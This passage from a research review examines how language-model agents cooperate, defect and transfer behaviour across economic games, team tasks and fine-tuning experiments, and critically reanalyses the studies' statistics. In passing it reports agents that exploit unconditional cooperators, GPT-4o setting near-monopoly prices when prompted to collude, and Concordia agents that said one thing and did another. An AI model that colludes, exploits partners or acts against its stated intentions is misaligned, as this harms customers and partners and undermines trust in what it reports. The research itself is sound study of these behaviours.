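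Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, report that models adapt quickly to a partner. They changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and measured how long players took to recover. The best-performing model took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4, so that model was not following a fixed habit.

The evidence is weak, though. Only ten people took part, the paper does not name the models, and its introduction says the models adapted more slowly than people. In the table, the model also cooperated in 66.8% of rounds after the switch and earned 4.01. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates this often can average at most 3.66 a round, even if its partner always cooperates. If 4.01 is an average per round, the two figures cannot describe the same rounds. The experiments with scripted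 partners are better evidence that some models adjust to what others do.

### The same dilemma in a moral story

A model can also respond to what a game is about. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) built MoralSim to study this in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. Nine models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared fund. Each game had a neutral version and three moral versions, in which a player could misreport earnings to a business partner, violate users' privacy or harm the environment.

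In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies compete for 100 users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50 (R). If only one violates it, that company gets 75 (T) and the other gets 25 (S). If both violate it, watchdogs notice and only 60 users sign up that month, 30 for each company (P).

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions. The smallest increase was Qwen3-235B's, from 0% to 7.9%, and the largest was GPT-4o's, from 20.1% to 68.1%. All nine cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early.

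Cooperating more in the moral versions can be reasonable. For example, violating privacy harms users, and the payoffs leave that harm out, so an agent that cared about users would have a reason to cooperate. But most models cooperated most when they could cheat a business partner and least when they could violate users' privacy, which is not the order we would expect if harm to outsiders were the main reason for cooperating. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, because the companies in the privacy and environmental stories were competitors. Lorè and Heydari had also found that models played the same game differently when it was described in a different setting.

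Small changes in phrasing mattered much less. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for two models without changing the story, cooperation changed by only 1.8 points on average. Huynh and colleagues' rewordings had little effect on most models' average contributions. The cash goal in their study did have a large effect, but the agents in MoralSim had no explicit goal.

Instructions about character can also work as intended. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines strategies that models wrote under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions. Claude 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other 99% of the time, and its aggressive ones never did. But in Han and colleagues' games, the word "selfish" often increased cooperation. One difference is that their models chose each move separately, but the games and prompts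 differed too.

### Differences between models and from people

Early studies found large differences between models. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), three models rarely defected first. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as unforgiving because a single defection made it defect for the rest of the game.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three examples from games that usually lasted ten rounds.

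| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | In the tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the maximizer described earlier, which cooperates until its partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus often cooperated even in the last round, which Affonso suggests is because it values cooperation for its own sake. But tit-for-tat also cooperates in the last round if its partner has just cooperated. Claude almost never cooperated after a defection, so it seems more likely to be copying its partner than valuing cooperation for its own sake. Affonso acknowledges that models that cooperate in the last round may just not reason backward from it.

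Cooperation also changed between versions. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would see defection roughly double, from about 50% to 94%. Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but the 33-fold figure is the drop in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to the still smaller GPT-5 Nano.

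The nine most advanced models played only fixed strategies, once per game and opponent, while the others also played each other, so some of the differences in overall cooperation between models may come from the opponents. Affonso calls the patterns "strategic personalities," but these results don't establish whether they predict what models do outside games.

A model can also match people's average cooperation without behaving like them. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network. They labeled the moves "green" and "brown" so that models would be less likely to recognize the game. Of nine models, Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and they used it for the remaining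 tests.

As in the human experiment, cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then leveled off. On a regular grid, it averaged 29%, compared with 37% among people. The researchers had picked the model that fitted best, which makes this similarity less impressive. Cooperation rates also varied much less among individual agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points, but this gap was small in a second network where some players had many more neighbors than others.

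On the grid, agents that had just defected also responded to cooperative neighbors in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random made the group's fluctuations more like those of the human group but did not correct this response.

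## Whether play in games predicts how language models work together on larger tasks

Affonso's comparison showed that language models differ widely in how often they cooperate in matrix games. If these differences carry over to larger tasks, they could help a developer choose models for a team that writes software or analyzes data. Testing a whole team is slow, while a set of short games takes a minute or two, so even a moderately reliable prediction would be useful.

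To predict how models work together from how they play games, researchers need models whose play differs consistently and an outcome measured outside the games. They also have to separate cooperativeness from general ability, because a more capable model may both understand a game's rules better and write a better report. Models may not play consistently, since changing the size of the payoffs or the story around them can change how much a model cooperates.

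### How well games predict what people do

People are fairly consistent from one game to another, which Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand named the "cooperative phenotype" in 2014. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports that cooperative behavior was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* also reports consistency among people who made ten different decisions anonymously. Those who were more generous tended to be more trusting and trustworthy, but willingness to punish uncooperative people was a separate tendency.

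Consistency between games doesn't guarantee that games predict behavior elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested this in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* by bringing the same people to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done twenty kinds of helpful act, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven one-shot games in which they could share £10, trust a partner with it or contribute it to a common fund. On the third, they did an unrelated task and, on their way out, met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone.

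Behavior in the games did not significantly explain any of the behavior outside them. Each participant faced only one staged situation, and a single act is a noisy measure of how helpful someone is, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. But the questionnaire covered far more behavior, and play in the games explained those answers poorly too.

Of 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez classify, seven found significant correlations between a game and behavior in the field, five found none, and fourteen had mixed findings. They suspect that researchers and journals favor positive results, which would make the link look stronger than it is. The version published in 2019, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis of this literature and again concludes that the games did a poor job of explaining behavior in the field.

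Language models at least make the measurement easier, because researchers can run the same model hundreds of times in each setting.

### Forty-one models, six games and a scientific report

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether play in games predicts how language models work together on larger tasks. They used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each played six games, normally with two groups of five players, and repeated each game 50 times.

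| Game | Each player's choice | Each player's payoff | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Effort from 0 to 10 | Twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus own effort | All choose 10 |
| Common pool | Take 0 to 10 tokens from a pool of 100 | Tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what is left | All take 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, then fine members of own group | The same, minus 1 for each fine imposed and 2 for each received | All take 0 |
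| Collective risk | Contribute 0 to 10 tokens in each of ten rounds | Tokens saved, with a 50% chance of losing them if the total is under 100 | About 1 per round |
| O-Ring | Withdraw 0 to 10 units for own work | 20 if both groups produce enough, minus units withdrawn | All withdraw 6 |
| Public goods | Keep 10 tokens or put them in a group or global pool | Tokens kept, plus 0.4 per token in the group pool and 0.15 per token in the global pool | All give to the group pool |

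The O-Ring game, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, needs more explanation. A player's quality is the number of units it withdraws divided by ten, and each group's output is

1000 × (share of the 200-unit pool left) × (the qualities of its five members multiplied together).

Both groups must produce at least 50. If all ten players withdraw 6 units, each group produces 54 and each player ends with 20 − 6 = 14. At 5 units each, output falls to 23 and everyone loses the 5 units they withdrew. At 10 units each, output is 500, far more than necessary, and each player ends with 10.

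For the larger task, Kumar and colleagues assembled four teams from copies of one language model. The teams worked on an artificial dataset about animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers or the location of resources. The first team prepared the data, the second built a predictive model, the third evaluated it, and the fourth wrote a scientific report. Each team had two or three agents, which could send messages and ask other teams to redo their work. The teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, and the project failed if the money ran out before the report was complete.

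GPT-5.4-mini then graded the reports on accuracy (finding the patterns the researchers had built into the data), quality (sound methods, specific numbers and use of the other teams' work) and completeness (having all seven standard sections). The table shows how much each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a model's behavior in a game was one standard deviation higher. The regression held constant each model's size, its scores on three benchmarks, and whether it reasoned at length before answering.

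| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort (weakest-link) | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger contributions (collective risk) | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More units withdrawn (O-Ring) | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More tokens taken (common pool) | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain) |
| More tokens taken (with sanctions) | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
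| More given to own group (public goods) | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Models that withdrew more in the O-Ring game wrote worse reports by all three measures. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate but lower in quality and missing more sections. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a language model's disposition to cooperate can be measured and is distinct from its general ability, and that developers can use games to screen models before deploying them in teams.

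### What the game scores measure

The O-Ring result is the most consistent in the table, but it is hard to interpret as a penalty for selfishness. Whatever a player withdraws comes out of its own payoff, and withdrawing more raises its group's output. If everyone else withdraws 10 units, one player can withdraw as little as 1 and both groups still succeed. If everyone else withdraws 6, one player withdrawing 5 makes its group fail. High withdrawals by the other players can therefore keep a group from failing when one member withdraws little.

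The paper's abstract links better reports to models that "invest in multiplicative team production." In this game, however, players invest by withdrawing units, and models that withdrew more wrote worse reports. Both statements can be true only if the models with poor reports were withdrawing well over 6 units, which is wasteful. The regression can't show this because it fits a single straight line, which treats an increase from 2 to 6 the same as one from 6 to 10.

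Some of the scores also seem to reflect how well a model understands the rules. Several small models chose numbers near the top of the range whatever the game. They made almost the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where about 1 was enough. Choosing high numbers is cooperative in the first game, selfish in the second and wasteful in the third. Kumar and colleagues note that these models failed to distinguish between the games. A model that misreads a short set of rules will probably struggle with a long workflow too, and the three benchmarks may not fully account for this.

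The prompts may have added to the confusion. As printed in the paper, one prompt for ten players says that eight of them will share the pool, and another for a group of five gives the group size as eight.

The common-pool and public goods games come closest to a prisoner's dilemma. Taking one more token from the common pool raises a player's payoff by 0.7 and lowers the other nine players' combined payoff by 2.7, whatever the others do. Keeping a token instead of giving it to the group raises a player's payoff by 0.6 and lowers the other four members' combined payoff by 1.6. Models that took less from the common pool wrote more accurate but lower-quality reports, while models that gave more to their group wrote less accurate but higher-quality ones. If a general willingness to cooperate explained the reports, the two games should have given similar results.

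The largest effects in the table are the least believable. An average model's predicted quality was about 0.60. Adding 0.651 for taking more tokens from the common pool gives 1.25, although the highest possible grade is 1. Taking more in the version with sanctions has an effect of almost the same size in the opposite direction. A model that takes a lot in one version probably takes a lot in the other, so the regression estimates the two effects from the few models that behaved differently in each. The contrast could reflect sensitivity to punishment, as Kumar and colleagues interpret it, or it could result from overlap between the two measures.

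### How much 41 models can show

The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other conditions. But each model has one score per game, so the analysis has only 41 data points for estimating the effects of six game scores and five measures of size and ability. Some models also count far more than others, since one small Granite model contributed 179 combinations and Gemma 4 31B contributed six.

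Kumar and colleagues gave each language model its own intercept, or starting level, in their regression analysis of play in the games, but not in their analysis of the reports. These intercepts allow for unexplained differences between models. If one model writes good reports for a reason that none of the measures capture, a regression without them counts each of its dozens of good results as separate evidence about its game scores and understates the uncertainty.

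A common rule of thumb shows how much this could matter. It widens each interval by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of results per model, here about 85 on average, and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that a model's results have in common. If ρ is only 3%, the intervals become 1.9 times as wide, and the link between weakest-link effort and accuracy is no longer distinguishable from zero. The O-Ring effects on quality and completeness would remain clear even if ρ were 50%. This is only a rough correction, but it suggests that those two effects are much more secure than the links with accuracy.

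The links with accuracy are also small. The effects of 0.019 and 0.023 are each about a tenth of a step on the grader's five-point scale. When two experts checked 50 reports, the grader's accuracy scores differed from theirs by 0.76 of a step on average. Averaging over many reports evens out random grading errors, but it doesn't correct a tendency to overrate a particular model's style.

In a robustness check, Kumar and colleagues estimated the game scores without letting the report grades influence them. The O-Ring effects hardly changed. The two common-pool effects on quality shrank from 0.651 to 0.418 and from −0.520 to −0.261, and the negative link between weakest-link effort and completeness became too uncertain to count as a finding. All these analyses fit the 41 models together. Predicting the results of model families left out of the fit would be a stronger test, and closer to the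 task of a developer who needs to predict how a new model will perform.

### A shared aim and a budget that rarely ran out

The science task also gave agents little reason not to cooperate. Each team's goal was a complete report, and no agent earned anything for itself by spending more. The only limited resource was the budget, and it was usually large enough. At the experiment's prices, a run with the median numbers of input and output tokens cost about 15 cents. The smallest budget was 50 cents, and only two of the 41 models spent more than that on average. Neither raising the budget nor hiding it from the agents had a detectable effect on accuracy, quality or completeness.

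A wasteful team therefore rarely deprived the next one of money. The task mostly tested whether agents could pass on usable work. It could not test whether they were willing to cooperate, and neither could the shared kitchens where Jha and colleagues trained their agents.

Kumar and colleagues also ran something close to a direct experiment. They added a theory-of-mind prompt, which encourages an agent to consider what others are thinking, to some of the games and some of the science runs. The same models ran with and without the prompt, so differences between models can't explain its effects. In the games, the prompt moved play 3.5% of the way from the selfish equilibrium toward the best outcome for everyone. In the science task, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality, so the small improvement in the games carried over to one of three outcomes.

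The prompt also did not significantly change how often teams used each other's files. Models that played more cooperatively did not use significantly more cooperative language in their team discussions, after the researchers corrected for testing many categories of words. These results give little evidence that a cooperative disposition improved the reports by changing how agents worked together.

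Screening language models with twenty repetitions of all six games, enough for a reliable score, takes about as long as three runs of the science task. A developer who cares about only one task might learn more by running that task three times. Game scores are more useful if they predict results across many tasks, because the developer has to measure them only once.

### Unfamiliar partners in written scenarios

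Agents had more reason to disagree in the Concordia contest, which followed the Melting Pot contest. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, a language model acts as game master. It describes a situation in words, reads each agent's proposed action, and decides what happens. Fruit merchants haggle over prices, workers decide whether to join a strike, friends with different tastes choose a pub, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In the fifth kind of scenario, contestants on a reality show play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, with time to talk before each decision.

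Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all using the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams could therefore change only the surrounding code, which controlled what the model remembered and how it reasoned before acting. The contest complements Kumar and colleagues' study, which kept the code the same and changed the model.

The organizers tested the agents in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as newcomers among strangers. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest, and only five clearly did better than the organizers' simple "rational agent." Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required agents to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behavior.

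Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios. The organizers acknowledge that the agents may have been fitted too closely to those scenarios, as Axelrod's evolved exploiters were to their eight opponents. The rankings also depended on which other agents were playing. The agent rated highest in the main evaluation was rated lowest of the six in the final, where the leading agents played one another. The winner, which looked for common ground while tracking its own expected profit, had ranked fourth in the main evaluation.

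These results show that an agent that is moderately cooperative in one setting can do badly in another, but they are weak evidence about current language models. Gemma 2 9B is small by today's standards, and it sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Teams also complained that agents said one thing and did another. This can't happen in a matrix game without conversation, because agents communicate only through their moves.

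The contest also measured skill at cooperating more than willingness to cooperate. The organizers designed most scenarios so that an agent earned more by finding opportunities for mutual gain. Even an agent that maximized only its own reward would have cooperated in those scenarios if it was competent enough to see the opportunity.

The reality show offers a small test of the question Kumar and colleagues asked. If an agent's score in the reality show predicted its scores in haggling, strikes and alliances, matrix games would measure something that carries over to other social situations. But the agents all use the same underlying model, so the comparison could reveal only differences between the teams' code.

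### A shared resource that agents can exhaust

GovSim, an earlier simulation, gives agents a clearer temptation to defect. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five copies of a language model share a resource in one of three scenarios. Each agent's goals are to consume as much as it can and to survive, but the resource lasts only if the group limits what it takes. The agents also talk to one another, which is not part of a payoff matrix.

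In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the original study, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication was essential to success. Disturbing a cooperating group increased inequality and sometimes caused cooperation to collapse. These results come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do.

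An agent that takes too much in GovSim may be selfish, or it may not foresee the consequences. One version of the prompt helps to separate these explanations by telling agents the most they can each take without shrinking the resource. An agent that holds back once it has this information probably hadn't foreseen the consequences, while one that still takes too much has a different problem, such as putting its own harvest first or not trusting the others. A prisoner's dilemma score could at best predict this second kind of failure, because the game's payoff table already states the consequences of every move.

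Later work has added ways for agents to govern themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim commons to study whether agents can change their own rules as the resource fails. It also lists recent studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among language-model agents. Such institutions make it harder to predict how a group will do from its play in a simple game, because good rules might let selfish models do well, and cooperative models might never agree on any rules.

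### A comparison that includes a temptation

A better test would measure how each of many models plays matrix games under several payoffs and wordings, then put the same model in a long task where agents have conflicting interests. For example, five agents could each write a separate report while sharing one limited budget. Each credit an agent spent on its own report would add 1 point to its score, and each credit it left for a shared fact-checking service would add 0.4 points to every agent's score. The incentives would match those of Kumar and colleagues' group pool, but agents would have to discover what to spend credits on and how their spending affected the others.

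Each model would also do the task with a single score for the whole group. If it worked well under the group score but overspent when agents had separate scores, it would be unwilling to cooperate rather than unable to do the task. The researchers could then check whether play in the games predicted how much behavior changed between the two scoring methods, using models they had not used to fit the prediction. Teams would need to mix different models, since a model that cooperates with its own copies may not cooperate with others.

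Kumar and colleagues come close to this design because they observed the same models in games and in a longer task, but the models in that task could not gain privately by letting the team down. Other researchers may already have run the fuller comparison. Much of what it requires already exists, since GovSim's code is public and many of the models in such simulations have also played matrix games.

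## Whether training a language model on games changes its conduct elsewhere

Researchers can fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on a game and then look for changes in its behavior elsewhere. This is the closest test of agent transfer in trained AI, because a model that has learned one game can also read the rules of another or act where there is no game. It is hard to tell what the model has learned, because training on one kind of prompt may teach it a principle or only to choose a particular word or position in a table.

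### Two moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt did not name the game and labeled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2." The researchers gave the model the payoff table and the previous round's moves and asked which action would earn the highest score. The opponent played tit-for-tat, and training lasted 1,000 episodes of five moves each.

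The prompt was the same for every version of the model, but the reward differed:

- The selfish version received its own points.
- The rule-based version lost 3 points if it defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and otherwise received nothing.
- The welfare-based version received the sum of both players' points.

The selfish version learned to defect almost every time. This is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat, but the training probably rewarded each move only for its immediate payoff, which is always one point higher for defecting. The rule-based version stopped defecting against cooperators, and the welfare-based version settled into mutual cooperation. Models trained selfishly for 500 episodes partly unlearned defection after another 500 with a moral reward.

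Tennant and colleagues then had each version play the prisoner's dilemma and four other games against a partner that moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4." In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. In defective coordination, both players do best if both choose the action that counts as defection. The table shows the two players' average combined points, calculated for a partner that picks each action half the time.

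| Game | Both cooperate | One of each | Both defect | Average if the model cooperates | Average if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The rule-based strategy carried over well. In all five games, the version trained on it almost never defected after its partner cooperated, and mostly defected after its partner defected. But the rule doesn't depend on payoffs, so the model only had to act the same way in every game.

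The welfare-based version cooperated nearly all the time, regardless of the game or its partner's earlier moves. In the first four games, a model aiming for the highest total could have done the same, so only defective coordination distinguishes that aim from a habit of cooperating. In that game, the habit lowers the average total from 4 to 1. The model had learned to cooperate, which was rewarded in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to seek the highest total.

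### The principle or the label

Renaming the actions was meant to show that the models understood the payoffs and had not just memorized two words. Further checks by Tennant and colleagues cast doubt on this. When they restored the original names but swapped their meanings, the models kept choosing the names they had learned. As a result, the selfish version looked very moral and the moral versions looked worse.

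The layout of the payoff table also mattered. Reordering only the rows or only the columns changed little, but when the researchers reversed both, the selfish version chose cooperation about as often as it had previously chosen defection. It had apparently learned to pick whichever action was in the lower left of the table.

In the main tests, the cooperative action still had the lower number and the top row, as in training. A model that had only learned to choose the lower-numbered action would therefore have produced the welfare-based results in all five games, and a model that repeated its partner's last label would have looked much like the rule-based version.

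The models' choices changed little when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. They became closer to random when the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, although the moral versions still leaned toward cleaning. In another test, the prompt mentioned a game and the partner's last action but gave no payoffs, and the models largely kept to their trained patterns. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the learned values may carry over to anything called a game, but they acknowledge that the models may be matching labels by their order. The second explanation seems more likely, because without payoffs neither action helps or harms anyone.

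It is also hard to tell how much training changed the model, because before fine-tuning Gemma seldom answered with one of the two permitted actions, even when the prompt told it to follow a moral value. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make generalization difficult to prove. The results with swapped labels support that objection. The experiment shows that a reward can change how a model plays, but gives little evidence that the reward taught the model a moral principle.

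### Games about numbers and harm outside them

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, fine-tuned language models with moral rewards on games that contained only numbers and no moral language. Its abstract reports that harmful actions then fell by up to 35% in interactive environments unrelated to the games. This happened after training on repeated public goods games but not on pairwise games of reciprocity. The complexity of the training game also had to match the model's ability.

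If the result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that cooperation learned in a game can carry over to conduct outside games. The abstract names neither the models nor the test environments, and "up to 35%" is the best case, not the average. Harmful actions could also fall because a model does less of everything, so the figure means little without a measure of how well the model completed its tasks.

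The difference between group and pairwise games may arise because reciprocity depends on what a partner did last, which gives a model no guidance on how to treat a bystander who hasn't done anything. In a public goods game, a contribution also benefits members who gave nothing, and a player cannot withhold it from one of them alone. A model that learns to give something up for the whole group can apply that to people it has no history with.

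Another possibility is that pairwise games are easier to solve with a shortcut. A round with two players and two moves has only four outcomes, so a model can earn its full reward by relying on a label. If five players each give between 0 and 10 tokens, a round has 161,051 possible outcomes, and it may be easier for the model to learn how giving affects the group than to find a shortcut. The model could still learn one, though, since "give the highest number" would work whenever full contribution was best.

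Under the second explanation, the difficulty of the game would matter more than the number of players. This would also fit the finding about ability, because a model can take shortcuts in a game that is too easy and learns nothing from one that is too hard. Researchers could separate the explanations by testing a pairwise game with many levels of giving and a group game with only two labelled moves. Either way, the result adds to the argument from breadth, because the kind of game mattered as well as the amount of variety.

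### Training on reasons as well as moves

Other researchers have trained models on written reasoning about games, which gives the models more to carry over than a choice between two labels. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) worked out the best choices in economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, for a purely self-interested player and for a moral one. The moral player balanced its own gain against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. They then fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on each player's choices and the reasoning behind them.

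Both versions were tested on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Both gave answers approving of cars that save the most lives. The self-interested version's answers were less favorable to buying such a car when the scenario put its own family at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was inside.

In another test, two sellers repeatedly set prices. The competitive price in the table is the one at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone.

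| Model | Prompt that encouraged collusion | Prompt that stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without this training | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral version | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

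Fine-tuning on games clearly changed conduct in these new settings. But the moral version set low prices, while its training formula implies that two sellers should favor the monopoly price. Under the formula, each seller considers what it would earn if both did the same, and the monopoly price gives them the most profit together. Low prices make sense only if customers count too, and the training games had no customers. The model may have carried over a general idea of acting morally, which it already had from human writing, instead of the formula. This was good for customers here, but it means a developer can't predict conduct in new settings from the formula alone.

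Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained an agent to persuade others to cooperate. They used the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five language-model agents. Teammates argue in turn and then vote on the team's move. A larger model, Kimi-K2, generated the training examples in scenarios about climate policy, pandemics and other subjects. The researchers kept examples in which the agent cooperated and gave principled reasons, whatever the opponent had done, and removed those that argued for retaliation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the examples they kept and called the result a "seed."

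In scenarios new to the seed, teams of ordinary Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of the five agents with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and a team of only seeds reached 95.6%. A single seed also raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65% to 92%, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on Mistral agents.

To test whether the seeds' arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues let the seeds state their votes but give no reasons. With one seed, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%, which is good evidence that the arguments helped. With four seeds, it fell from 98% to 50%, which is hard to interpret because four votes out of five are a majority. Either the seeds did not always vote to cooperate when they could give no reasons, or the average includes an opposing team that defected.

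The researchers then placed the seeds, without further training, in a version of Sugarscape where a hundred agents needed both sugar and spice to live. The agents could negotiate trades and then honor or break their agreements. Every agent received the same prompt telling it to be an exploiter, so the two populations differed only in whether they had been fine-tuned.

| Outcome in Sugarscape | Ordinary Qwen agents | Fine-tuned agents |
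|---|---|---|
| Interactions that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average life, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

These are large differences, and the agents had to move from voting in teams to bargaining in pairs. But trade usually benefits both sides in this world, because half the agents use a lot of sugar and the other half use a lot of spice. The success rate also combines agreeing on a trade with keeping the agreement, and only the second requires resisting a temptation to cheat, so part of the fine-tuned agents' advantage may come from being better at reaching deals. Each agent also had a score for its moral outlook, from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). The fine-tuned agents' scores rose by only 0.046 from a start of −0.8, which is weak support for Hsing and colleagues' suggestion that training gave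 the agents a disposition that reshapes their beliefs.

Zheng, Hsing and colleagues report the same main results in *Alignment Propagation*. They also found that, to spread cooperation, seeds had to make up about 50% of a population that negotiated in pairs, compared with 20% of a group that debated openly. This suggests that a developer who controls a few agents in a large market could influence it less than the team results imply. Agents that learned from examples that contained no retaliation might also be easy to exploit, as unconditional cooperators are.

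### When points are the only reward

Most developers who train agents on games or negotiations would probably reward success rather than cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward by training several open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own points. Agents became greedy in all three games, although every model had been more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma before training.

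Trust-and-Split, the richest of the games, lets players talk. Two players divide ten coins, and each sees only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests. If they tell the truth about their hands and give every coin to the winner, they earn 100 points between them, an average of 50 each. If both always ask for all ten coins, they average 27.5 each.

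Piche and colleagues compared ordinary training with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how a move affects the partner. The "advantage" of a move is how much better the rest of the game went for a player than it did in other runs of the same game. If A is the agent's own advantage and B is its partner's, the method credits a move in round t with

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ, summed over all earlier rounds k.

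γ reduces the weight of more distant rounds, and β sets how much the partner matters. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's only earlier round had an advantage of +2, the discounted sum is 1.8 and the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or about 3.9, so training encourages the move. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is about −5.9 and training discourages the move. Ordinary training uses only the −1, so it discourages the move in both cases. The extra term therefore favors helping a partner when earlier rounds went well for the agent and withholding help when they went badly, which is close to reciprocity.

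The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators are agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' points.

| First agent and partner | First agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
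| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment mostly produced agents that cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy partners. These agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, so they had learned something narrower than concern for others. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. If those two runs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The method failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, where the agents' output became malformed.

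Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two richer games. Lerer and Peysakhovich also had difficulty adapting tit-for-tat to video games.

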